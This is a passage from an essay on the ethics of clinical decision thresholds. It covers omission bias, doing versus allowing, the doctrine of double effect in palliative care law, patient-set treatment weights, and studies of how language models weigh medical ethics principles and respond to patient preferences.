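An alarm advises clinicians rather than treating patients itself, but some people judge harmful advice to be worse than harmful silence. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment about a tennis player, John, who can beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, he recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, Lendl chooses the dressing before John can speak, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and nobody thought his silence was worse. The other 23 saw no moral difference, possibly because John's malice overshadowed it, as in the bathtub cases.

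Advice to wait is harder to classify. Suppose the woman's doctor is about to start the drip, a language model recommends holding the antibiotics, and the infection gets worse. The model didn't start the infection, but its advice removed a treatment that would have held it back. Foot calls removing an obstacle to harm "enabling" and treats it as a kind of allowing. Quinn would count it as doing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put enabling in between, and think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. If the doctor had no plan to give antibiotics, the advice removed nothing. So how much weight the harm deserves may depend on what the doctor would have done without the software, which the software usually has no way to determine.

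Quinn's account suits automation because he thinks that a person can do harm through the action of an object. On his view, a passenger who could stop a train, but lets it run over someone because it is taking him where he wants to go, kills that person without moving. A hospital whose protocol starts antibiotics after every alert is in much the same position. Even if nobody on the night shift made a decision, the hospital can't say that the drug's harms merely happened.

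A separate difficulty is whether the prohibition on causing harm applies to the machine itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Kamm's argument that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so a prohibition based on that status would cover both. Some philosophers instead base the prohibition on the agent's own point of view, which may not apply to a machine without experiences. Woollard thinks that the position of designers and users depends partly on norms that people have yet to establish. For example, if a ward stops its regular checks because it has an alarm, everyone may come to treat the alarm as responsible for catching problems.

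Using this distinction to assign blame risks circularity. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggest that people's moral judgements affect whether they classify behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks a hospital was careless may therefore say its silent alarm caused a death rather than allowed it, and then cite that classification as grounds for blame.

### What the extra weight costs

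Counting harms of intervention double gives a threshold of 18%, at which the sepsis alert's net benefit is 0.040 − 0.190 × 2/9, or about −0.002. If the hospital switches the alert off, its 1,000 patients lose the 170 units they would have gained from it.

A hospital that can adjust the cut-off has a less costly option. The stricter setting from the earlier example catches 20 of the 50 cases of sepsis and makes 30 false alarms. Here are the two settings, in units of benefit after the extra weight:

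| Weight on harms of intervention | Treatment threshold | Original alert | Stricter cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 170 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 75 | 135 |
| 2 | 18% | −20 | 120 |
| 3 | 25% | −210 | 90 |

The original alert stops being worth using at a weight of about 1.9, but the stricter setting becomes preferable to it at only 1.125. When outcomes are counted without the extra weight, patients lose 20 units under the stricter setting, compared with 170 if the alert is switched off. Much of the damage in the simple example therefore comes from having only an on/off switch.

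The simple doubling also raises the threshold slightly too little, because the 9 units of benefit are net of any harm the drug does to patients who have sepsis. If that harm is 1 unit, the benefit before harm is 10 units, and doubling the harm leaves 8. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 8), or 20%.

The doctrine at least avoids the odd result of two hospitals treating the same woman differently because their default settings differ. Foot's later papers count both starting a harmful process and keeping one going as doing harm. A hospital that gives antibiotics to everyone with a fever is therefore responsible for the drugs' effects, even if continuing them takes no new decision. The drug's harms get the extra weight under either default, so the threshold is about 18% in both hospitals.

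### The vaccination experiment

So far, the case for giving extra weight to causing harm rests on intuitions about examples. Some psychologists think these intuitions come from omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action. Researchers have since looked for this bias in language models.

In an experiment that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10, but most answered well below 9. These reluctant participants averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. An answer of 5 counts a death from the vaccine about twice as heavily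 as a death from flu, which is the same doubling that switches off the sepsis alert.

Baron and Ritov argue that this is a bias because it stops people from achieving the outcomes they want. A defender of the doctrine can reply that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, since people may also care about what they themselves do. That reply is good against the general argument but rather weak in this case, because the parent is choosing for one child, who bears both risks. It would be strange to accept a higher chance of the child's death to avoid having caused it.

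In one variation, the experimenters said that the children the vaccine would kill would otherwise have died of flu, and the reluctance fell sharply. This suggests that the participants weren't thinking of one child, and may have seen the vaccine as sacrificing some children to save others, which is where Foot's distinction has most force. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012, a reprint of the original paper) also reports greater reluctance when the deaths were confined to a "risk group", even though the overall risk was the same and no test could tell who was in the group.

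### Physicians and the pooled evidence

Doctors can also favor inaction when it is the worse option, even though they make such decisions all the time. *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (Aberegg and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey sent to 500 lung specialists, of whom 125 replied. Each got one of two versions of the same cases. In a case of septic shock, 50% chose the worse option when it meant leaving things as they were, compared with 29% when it didn't. In a case of possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the figures were 71% and 53%. A third case, about tube feeding, showed no clear difference.

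In the embolism case described by Aberegg and Terry (2004) in *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists*, the patient probably had no clot, and doctors had to choose between sending him home and investigating further. They were more likely to continue the investigation if somebody had already ordered it and they would have had to cancel it, so doing nothing meant more testing. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, likewise note that omission bias can lead to unnecessary tests as well as missed treatment. A tendency to leave existing orders alone is different from a belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The doctrine doesn't support the doctors who let the tests run, because the tests might injure the patient.

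Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples. On average, people judged harm through action more harshly than harm through inaction by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), a moderate difference. They found some signs of publication bias, but the effect survived most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, so a hospital can't tell from the pooled figure how far the bias would shift its choice of cut-off.

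### Replies to the charge of bias

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb dispute the vaccination results in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision* (2003). Asking people for the highest risk they would accept makes them weigh probabilities against the badness of outcomes, which is difficult. Connolly and Reb instead asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose whether to vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. Anyone who gave extra weight to harm from the vaccine should have refused it, yet a clear majority in both groups vaccinated. Their choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, and in follow-up studies few of them mentioned action or inaction as a reason.

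Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, also found no effect when 202 women rated the severity of identical symptoms caused by either a vaccine or the disease. But a person can think two fevers equally severe and still object more to causing one. Jiménez and colleagues cite studies in which people's answers to the hypothetical vaccination question predicted whether they actually vaccinated. Those answers probably reflect something real, even if the average of 5 in 10,000 is too unreliable to use as a weight.

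The majority that vaccinated may have been choosing what seemed normal. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, discuss evidence for such a bias and for an opposite bias towards action. In medicine, the preference for action over inaction is called commission bias. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* gives the example of a trainee doctor who treats a patient for a kidney infection instead of a simpler urinary infection because he worries more about missing something serious than about harm from the antibiotics. *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration* suggests that doctors may underestimate the harms of overprescribing because a rare bad result from the infection is more vivid to them.

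If doctors do lean this way with antibiotics, giving extra weight to the drug's harms might bring their decisions closer to what is best for patients. But that would be a reason to correct the estimate of harm, and it would disappear once the estimate was accurate. The argument also depends on weaker evidence than there is for omission bias. The trainee is a teaching example, and *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* warns that some biases in prescribing have appeared only in hypothetical studies.

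Even a well-established psychological explanation wouldn't refute the doctrine. Psychologists can explain why people believe that seven plus five is twelve, and the sum is still correct. To undermine the intuition, they would have to show that people would have it whether or not the distinction mattered. One attempt draws on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. On this account, people may object to killing merely because they see it as a loss, and see letting die as the absence of a gain.

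Kamm answers with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get protection against poisonous snakes that are about to reach the town. He can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six people stand to lose the lives they now have, so the difference between losses and missed gains can't explain why it still seems wrong to kill the one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Camilla Colombo takes a more moderate position. She treats the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for identifying when someone is especially responsible for a harm, reliable in ordinary cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. Choosing a cut-off for 1,000 patients, most of whom the person choosing will never meet, is not an ordinary case in the way that running someone over is.

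## Double effect: intended harms and foreseen side effects

People who hold the third view think it matters whether someone intended a harm or merely foresaw it. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. This distinction differs from the one between doing and allowing, because people can intend harms that they only allow. In Rachels's bathtub case, Jones intended the child's death without causing it.

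### The four conditions

The doctrine goes back to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had argued that nobody may kill in self-defence. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, saving your own life and killing the attacker, and that you need intend only the first. He added that the defence becomes unlawful if you use more violence than you need. Later Catholic writers turned this into four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives Joseph Mangan's version from 1949, which amounts to this:

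1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

Many defenders also expect the person to look for less harmful alternatives.

Suppose a man with cancer has a few days to live and is in severe pain. Two doctors want to end his pain. One would give him morphine, expecting it to shorten his life, though it may not. The other would inject a drug to kill him.

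| Condition | Morphine | Lethal injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act good or neutral | Met | Depends on whether the act is "injecting a drug" or "killing" |
| Only the good effect intended | Met | Not met, because the doctor plans the death |
| Bad effect not the means | Met, because the drug relieves pain while he is alive | Not met, because the pain stops only when he dies |
| Serious enough reason | Met | Met, if it was for the morphine |

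The condition about means separates the morphine from the lethal injection. If the man is alive and comfortable the next morning, the morphine has worked, but the plan to kill him has failed. The injection also fails the condition about intention, but only because anyone who plans to achieve an end by some means also intends the means. The condition about the act itself doesn't help much, since anyone who uses it to reject the injection has already decided that the injection is a wrongful killing. The condition about reasons excludes other cases, such as one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she intended only to relieve the pain.

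Sedation is harder to classify. When nothing else controls a dying patient's symptoms, doctors sometimes use continuous deep sedation. *Lessons from the literature* (International Association for Hospice and Palliative Care, 2022) describes this as giving sedatives continuously with the intention of keeping the patient unconscious. Unconsciousness is therefore the means of relief. The doctrine can still permit the sedation if unconsciousness is not a grave harm to someone who would otherwise be in agony.

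McIntyre (2004), in *The Double Life of Double Effect*, notes that in what American writers call terminal sedation, doctors also withhold food and fluids, so some patients die of dehydration rather than their disease. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock conclude that the doctrine of double effect would forbid the practice, because doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment to hasten death. A defender can reply that sedating the patient and withholding fluids are separate decisions, and that the patient's refusal of fluids may justify the second. That seems right, but it means that double effect justifies only the sedation.

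Quinn proposed a modern version of double effect that depends on whether people are harmed because the agent deliberately involved them in something to further a purpose. The agent doesn't have to intend the harm itself. Quinn argues that harming people in this way, which he calls direct agency, isn't always wrong but needs more justification than harming them incidentally, because of the "morally offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes."

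This reason is weak in the dying man's case if he asked for the injection, because the purpose is then his own. Quinn's definition also covers risky surgery, because the surgeon deliberately operates on the patient and the operation may kill her. Presumably the surgery is acceptable because it's for her benefit and she agreed to it. Much again depends on consent, as it did in deciding whether to count a drug's harms double.

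### Intention in court

In 1957 an English court tried John Bodkin Adams, a family doctor, for murdering an elderly patient, Edith Morrell, with morphine and heroin. The prosecution suggested that Adams feared she would change her will. The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that doctors have no special defence to murder. But he said that when a patient can't recover, a doctor is "entitled to do all that is proper and necessary to relieve pain", even if this incidentally shortens life.

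The jury acquitted Adams after 46 minutes. University Hospital Southampton's *Doctrine of double effect* presumes that the jurors thought he was only trying to relieve her pain. But the defence had produced nurses' notebooks that recorded much smaller doses than the prosecution alleged, so the jurors may have doubted that he killed her. *R v Adams* matters more for Devlin's direction than for the verdict.

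The direction fits awkwardly with the rest of English murder law, which can treat a death as intended if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1997), a speaker warned that a jury might infer intent even when a doctor had aimed to relieve distress, and that the judge would then have to impose a life sentence. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Ministry of Justice* (2014) restates that a doctor commits no offence by hastening death if the purpose of the treatment is to relieve pain and suffering. In a 1993 judgment quoted in the Australian record ACT Hansard (1994), Lord Goff instead thought such treatment was lawful because it was in the patient's best interests.

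In the US Supreme Court case *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), doctors challenged New York's ban on assisted suicide, arguing that it was inconsistent with letting patients refuse life support. In response, Chief Justice William Rehnquist appealed partly to intent. The law, he wrote, distinguishes actions people take "because of" a result from those they take "in spite of" it. A doctor who gives strong painkillers may want only to ease pain, but one who assists a suicide must intend the patient to die.

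Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but doubted this reasoning. He argued that a doctor who prescribes lethal drugs may also want only to ease suffering and respect the patient's wishes. A defender of double effect can answer that Stevens described the doctor's aim but left out the means, since the drugs ease suffering by killing the patient. But this answer doesn't help with terminal sedation, which the Court accepted. The Court replied that it didn't claim intent differed in every case, but that the state could rely on a generally reasonable distinction because nobody is omniscient.

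McIntyre objects that the Court switches between two principles. The Court assumes that a doctor whose drugs cause a patient's death didn't intend the death, but when a doctor stops treatment so that the patient will die, it attributes the death to the disease.

### Whether the drugs shorten life

The doctrine of double effect is needed to justify pain relief only if the relief hastens death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that it does, though many commentators have assumed so. The encyclopedia cites a 2003 review by Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns, and a 1998 survey of the research by Susan Anderson Fohr, *The Double Effect of Pain Medication*. *The Double Effect of Pain Medication* quotes one commentator who called the hastening "unavoidable", but reports a broad consensus that opioids rarely depress breathing when doctors use them properly.

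The survival data for opioids are less clear than that consensus. *Effect of Opioids on Survival in Patients with Cancer* describes a systematic review that included 13 studies of patients in their last days or weeks. Some linked higher doses to shorter survival, some to longer survival, and others found no association. Most of the studies were retrospective and had poor methods. They often compared high doses with low ones, but the cutoff could be hundreds of milligrams of morphine a day, so many "low-dose" patients were also taking a lot. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence about modest doses.

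Researchers in Japan analysed 1,827 patients with advanced cancer from 58 palliative care institutions, 269 of whom received continuous deep sedation. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them comparable, median survival was 22 days with sedation and 26 days without. Over the whole follow-up, however, the two groups died at almost the same rate (hazard ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.17). The volume of artificial fluids made no clear difference to this result.

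The Japanese researchers counted survival from enrolment, so they could easily have missed a loss of a few hours at the end. Their method also biases the comparison slightly in favour of sedation, because patients had to live long enough to receive it. *Association between continuous deep sedation and survival time*, a retrospective Korean study, avoided this by counting from the start of sedation, or from an estimated equivalent date for patients who never had it. The 311 sedated patients lived about 1.4 times as long as a weighted comparison group. Errors in the estimated dates, or remaining differences between the groups, could explain this result, so it doesn't establish that sedation prolongs life by that much.

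*Propofol for palliative sedation* warns that sedation can also look more dangerous than it is, because doctors tend to sedate patients with more advanced disease or worse symptoms. Sedation still carries some risk for an individual patient. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation?* describes a study in which 4 of 18 deeply sedated patients temporarily stopped breathing, compared with 1 of 32 whose sedation was proportional to their symptoms. The investigators didn't consider any death probably or definitely due to the drugs.

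So specialist care probably doesn't shorten life much on average, and possibly not at all. If so, the doctor in the standard example usually causes no death that the doctrine would need to excuse. The doctrine may still matter for small risks, and for withholding fluids from a sedated patient who could otherwise have lived for weeks.

*The Attitudes of Indian Palliative-care Nurses and Physicians to Pain Control* cites a survey in which 17% of Japanese oncologists and palliative care physicians considered sedation practically indistinguishable from hastening death. Sathornviriyapong, Nagaviroj and Anothaisintawee (2016), in *The association between different opioid doses and the survival of advanced cancer*, note that fear of hastening death can make doctors reluctant to prescribe opioids, which leaves patients in pain. Repeating the doctrine's best-known example, in which pain relief kills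 the patient, may therefore contribute to harms of omission.

### Telling a means from a side effect

Pruss (2020), in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, describes an old obstetric case in which a surgeon crushes a fetus's skull so that the fetus can pass through the birth canal. The surgeon needs only to make the head smaller. The plan would still work if the fetus somehow survived, so the death seems to count as a side effect. By the same reasoning, a doctor who gives a lethal injection could say that he intended only to stop the patient's brain from registering pain.

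Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if people intend only what is strictly necessary for their plan. The problem also undermines the test used to distinguish the two doctors, which was whether the plan would have failed if the patient had survived.

Quinn's version deals with the skull case, because the surgeon deliberately does something to the fetus that kills it. But Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues that people can do some apparently permissible acts for the same reasons Quinn finds objectionable. If those reasons make an act wrong, his justification forbids acts the doctrine is supposed to allow. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, proposes relying on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts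 as doing something. Most people would say that crushing a skull is killing, whatever the surgeon says about head size. This approach is sensible for familiar acts but less useful for setting a software cut-off, because people don't yet have much shared understanding of that act.

Ordinary judgements about intention may also be circular. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People may say this person intended the workman's death, but not say the same of someone who diverts the trolley to save five people, although the death plays the same part in both plans.

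Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson make the more basic objection that intentions show something about the agent, or about how the agent deliberated, but don't settle whether the act is permissible. Thomson imagines a patient in pain whose only available doctor would inject a pain-relieving drug in order to kill. If the doctrine makes the injection wrong for that reason, the patient has to go on suffering because of the doctor's intention.

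One reply is that intentions affect what people do next. A doctor who wants the patient comfortable stops increasing the dose once the pain is under control, while one who wants the patient dead keeps increasing it. Aquinas's warning about excessive violence seems to rest on a similar idea. This is a good reason to care about intentions, but anyone who relies on it partly concedes the objection. If both doctors would give the same dose and then stop, the reply doesn't explain why only one of them is permitted to give it.

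Critics also suspect that doctors use the doctrine as cover. The doctors who challenged New York's law said the doctrine let physicians bring about death while keeping "plausible deniability". McIntyre answers that the doctrine, properly understood, gives no such cover, because a doctor who shows that a death was only a side effect must still show that the reason was good enough and that no less harmful treatment was available.

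She compares the misuse to a professor's reasoning about grades. The professor foresees that a low mark will discourage a student but doesn't have to consider this, because the norms of grading require marks to reflect the quality of the work. No comparable norm lets doctors or people who build alarms ignore a death.

### Whose intention counts in a recommendation

Computer scientists have tried to program the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, treat intentions as crucial in themselves, apart from consequences. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a different approach by Berreby and colleagues, whose rules forbid an action if it is bad in itself, if it has a bad effect that leads to the good one, or if its overall effects are bad. A program could check these rules using a model of causes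 and effects, without having any intentions. Both approaches concern machines that choose actions, so applying them to software that advises clinicians is an inference, and so is the discussion that follows.

A sepsis alarm compares a number with a cut-off and has no plan that would fail if the patient survived. A machine-learning model has an objective, in the sense of a quantity that its training minimises, but its developers chose that quantity for their own reasons. Clinicians also have intentions, but a doctor who follows a tool's advice to end a patient's rehabilitation may want only what is best for the patient and may not know that somebody designed the tool to save money. Her good intentions may excuse her for following the advice, but they don't justify designing the tool that way.

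The best candidates are therefore the people who chose the objective and the cut-off, but even they may not share a single intention. One member of a hospital committee may want to spare patients needless antibiotics, another to save nurses' time, and a third may simply accept the manufacturer's default. In that case it makes more sense to ask how the harm contributes to the benefit, whether the benefit is large enough and whether there was a less harmful option.

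The hospital with the ward of 1,000 patients foresees that its alert will miss 10 cases of sepsis, but missing them isn't its means of sparing other patients needless treatment, since the alert would spare just as many if it caught every case. The harm avoided by not treating everybody also outweighs the harm of the missed cases. The hospital therefore seems to meet the doctrine's conditions, provided it does what it reasonably can to find those 10 patients, such as keeping up the nurses' regular checks.

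A hospital can violate the doctrine of double effect without intending any harm. The stricter cut-off misses more cases and leaves patients 20 units worse off than the original alert does. Unless that cut-off also helps other people, the hospital's reason for accepting the extra missed cases isn't good enough.

Suppose an insurer wants to spend less on rehabilitation and tunes a tool until it recommends ending 200 of 1,000 courses. If only 120 of the courses are useless, at least 80 patients must lose care that would have helped them, however accurate the tool is. The insurer can't reach its target without ending these patients' care, whereas the hospital would be glad to have no missed cases.

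The insurer could still argue, as in the skull example, that it intends only to stop paying and would save just as much if the 80 patients recovered on their own. Quinn's version is a better reply, because the insurer deliberately arranges for these patients to get less care, which leaves them worse off.

That doesn't make every attempt to save money wrong. Quinn describes two groups of doctors who leave the hardest cases untreated. The first group does so because scarce resources will save more people elsewhere, and the second does so to study the disease. Only the second group uses the patients. A public health service that moves money from rehabilitation to treatments that help more people looks more like the first group. So the case against the insurer probably depends less on its wish to save money than on where the money goes and what care it promised its members.

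Intentions may matter most when circumstances change. Suppose two hospitals install the same sepsis alert with the same cut-off, one to spare patients needless drugs and the other to cut its spending on treatment. Their patients fare equally well, and on Scanlon's view either both cut-offs are permissible or neither is. Then the manufacturer offers a free update that catches five more cases of sepsis with no extra false alarms. The first hospital's aim gives it no reason to refuse the update, but the second's does, because treating five more patients would increase its spending.

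## The view that patients and clinicians should set the balance

Two patients on the ward of 1,000 set off the sepsis alert, so each has a 17.4% chance of having sepsis. For the first, as before, antibiotics would do 9 units of good if she has sepsis and 1 unit of harm if she doesn't, so her threshold is 10% and she should get the drug. The second spent weeks in hospital with a gut infection after an earlier course. Her risk of another is no higher than anyone else's, but she would find it three times as bad. Her threshold is at least 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, so her doctor should wait for test results. Although the software estimated both risks correctly, it would give one of these patients the wrong advice if it used the same cut-off for both.

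According to the fourth view, designers shouldn't build a fixed weighting into software, because the person who will suffer the two harms should decide how to weigh them against each other. Someone who counts harms equally can accept both patients' thresholds. The disagreement is about a patient who would rather be injured by an infection than by a drug, even if the injuries were equally bad. On the first view, she has an omission bias that will probably leave her worse off. On the fourth view, this is her decision, much as she may refuse the drug altogether. Giving extra weight to harms of intervention was hard to justify when a hospital imposed it on 1,000 patients, but it is much easier when the patient asks for it.

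### Patients with the same risk

Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy* (2021), Brodney, Valentine and colleagues surveyed 304 American adults who weren't taking one. Participants entered their age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into a standard risk calculator. They then saw their ten-year risk with and without a statin, read about side effects such as muscle injury and diabetes, and said whether they would want the drug.

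| Ten-year risk | Participants | Wanted a statin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5% | 123 | 31% |
| 5% or more | 181 | 55% |
| 10% or more | 120 | 59% |
| 20% or more | 80 | 75% |
| 25% or more | 74 | 81% |

One widely used US guideline recommends statins from a risk of 10% for people with at least one other risk factor. If software applied only a 10% cut-off to the participants in Brodney and colleagues' study, it would recommend a statin to 49 people who didn't want one and fail to recommend it to 66 who did, together 38% of the sample. Of the six cut-offs the study reports, 25% matches participants' wishes most often, but it still goes against the wishes of 30%.

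Some of this disagreement may come from confusion rather than different values. Participants averaged 56% on four questions about statins and their own risk. Among those with a risk above 10%, 27 of the 32 who got every question wrong wanted a statin, compared with 15 of the 37 who got at least three right. But even the better-informed group was divided, so better explanations probably wouldn't produce a threshold that suits nearly everyone.

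Doctors can't simply substitute their own weighing of benefit and harm for their patients'. In 2001, Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues asked patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and physicians how many extra bleeds per 100 patients over two years they would accept from warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with the condition. Patients would accept 17.4 on average, and physicians 10.3. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* also reports that the two groups weighed strokes and bleeds differently. In the 2001 study, physicians gave more weight to the harm of intervention, so letting patients decide would have led to more treatment.

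### Shared decision-making and adjustable thresholds

*Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* describes shared decision-making as a process in which the doctor invites the patient to take part, helps her compare the options, asks what she values and reaches a decision with her. Doctors use it mainly for treatments whose benefits and harms people value differently. Statins for people who have never had a heart attack are arguably one such treatment, according to *Decisions on statin therapy by patients' opinions about survival gains*.

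Doctors can ask patients directly how they weigh a treatment's harms against its benefits. *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* describes a Polish clinic where doctors showed patients with atrial fibrillation a card numbered from 0 to 12 and asked how many major bleeds they would accept to prevent one major stroke. Suppose a drug would prevent two major strokes and cause five major bleeds per 100 patients. The drug is worth taking for a patient who answers 4, because she considers two strokes as bad as eight bleeds. A patient who answers 2 considers them only as bad as four bleeds, so she should do without it.

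Software can show only the estimated risks, which is simpler but leaves a busy doctor to weigh them. Alternatively, it can take the patient's own weighting as an input and calculate her threshold for acting. This requires a number that most patients have never had to think about, and a fallback for those who can't give one.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's goals and helps doctors discuss them. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She warns that if the value judgements in such a system are fixed and hidden, medicine may become more paternalistic again.

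Even a flexible tool can misrepresent what a patient wants if it reduces her goals to a weight. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, who has to choose between chemotherapy and palliative care. She prefers a longer life to comfort, but only because she hopes to see her granddaughter's birth. An algorithm that maximises life-years seems to fit this preference, but if chemotherapy won't keep her alive until the birth, the extra weeks may not be worth the discomfort. To discover this, her doctor has to know why the algorithm recommends a treatment and why Alice wants more time, not just what the algorithm maximises.

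### Inferring a model's values from its choices

A language model that gives advice without asking the patient anything still has to weigh the considerations. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, an instrument that uses a model's choices to infer how it weighs them. It uses Beauchamp and Childress's four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's own decisions), beneficence, non-maleficence and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly).

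VALUEPRISM consists of 50 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures are disproportionate. The options are to continue intensive care or to take her off the ventilator that day and keep her comfortable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the rest.

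Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once. Twelve language models answered every case ten times, on a setting that lets a model's answers vary. Neither group saw the labels that show how each option relates to each principle: +1 if the option promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. For each principle, Δ is the first option's label minus the second's. A regression then finds the four weights that best predict p, the share of answers that choose the first option:

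log(p/(1 − p)) = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

Suppose the first option promotes beneficence, the second promotes autonomy, and they don't otherwise differ. Then Δ_B is 1 and Δ_A is −1. If a model's weights are 1.0 for beneficence and 0.3 for autonomy, the right-hand side is 0.7, and the model should choose the first option about 67% of the time. Chandak and colleagues rescaled the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

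The physicians often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of the votes. In 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians.

This comparison doesn't show that models are more rigid than doctors, because each physician answered only once and might well have given the same answer ten times. The difference matters because patients who see 25 doctors get a range of opinions, whereas patients who all consult the same model mostly get one. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture.

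The models also differed from one another:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the twelve models were within the physicians' range, defined as the distance from the pooled profile that included 95% of individual physicians. This test is easy to pass because the physicians varied widely, with weights on autonomy from 17% to 81%. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy less than 13%. Under a second statistical method, which pulled the physicians' profiles closer together, four more models were probably outside the range. When Chandak and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6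 Sol in July 2026, it was just inside the range, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

VALUEPRISM counts an option as violating non-maleficence if it introduces a foreseeable harm or fails to prevent one. Because harms of intervention and harms of omission get the same label, the profile is very weak evidence of how a model balances them against each other, and the 52.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 does not show a tendency to hold back. The profile is better evidence of how readily a model overrides a patient's wishes to prevent either kind of harm.

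Even that evidence depends on labels that physicians disagreed about. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels. With the new labels, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle, although the ranking of the models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same.

The cases also force a choice between two options. Physicians and models could not ask the family a question, try a treatment for a few days or find a compromise, though these steps make up much of shared decision-making. Without the instruction to choose, models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of answers. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and no one was on the panel as a patient. If patients should set the balance, resembling some doctor is not enough to make a model acceptable.

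### Whether models respond to what a patient wants

A model's default matters less if the model departs from it when a patient states a preference. Chandak and colleagues came close to testing this by reversing the phrases that expressed values in each case, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment. Three models departed from their usual recommendation 23% of the time, compared with 3% when the same text was run again. Not every phrase concerned the patient's wishes, so the 23% is only a rough guide to how often a patient's preference changes the recommendation.

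In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) had four models current in early 2026 advise on a cancer case and a heart case. The patient stated either no preference or one of twelve, such as caring more about quality of life than its length. The models rated how aggressive their own advice was from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Some preferences should have moved the rating in a particular direction, and between 62.5% and 100% of these did so, depending on the model.

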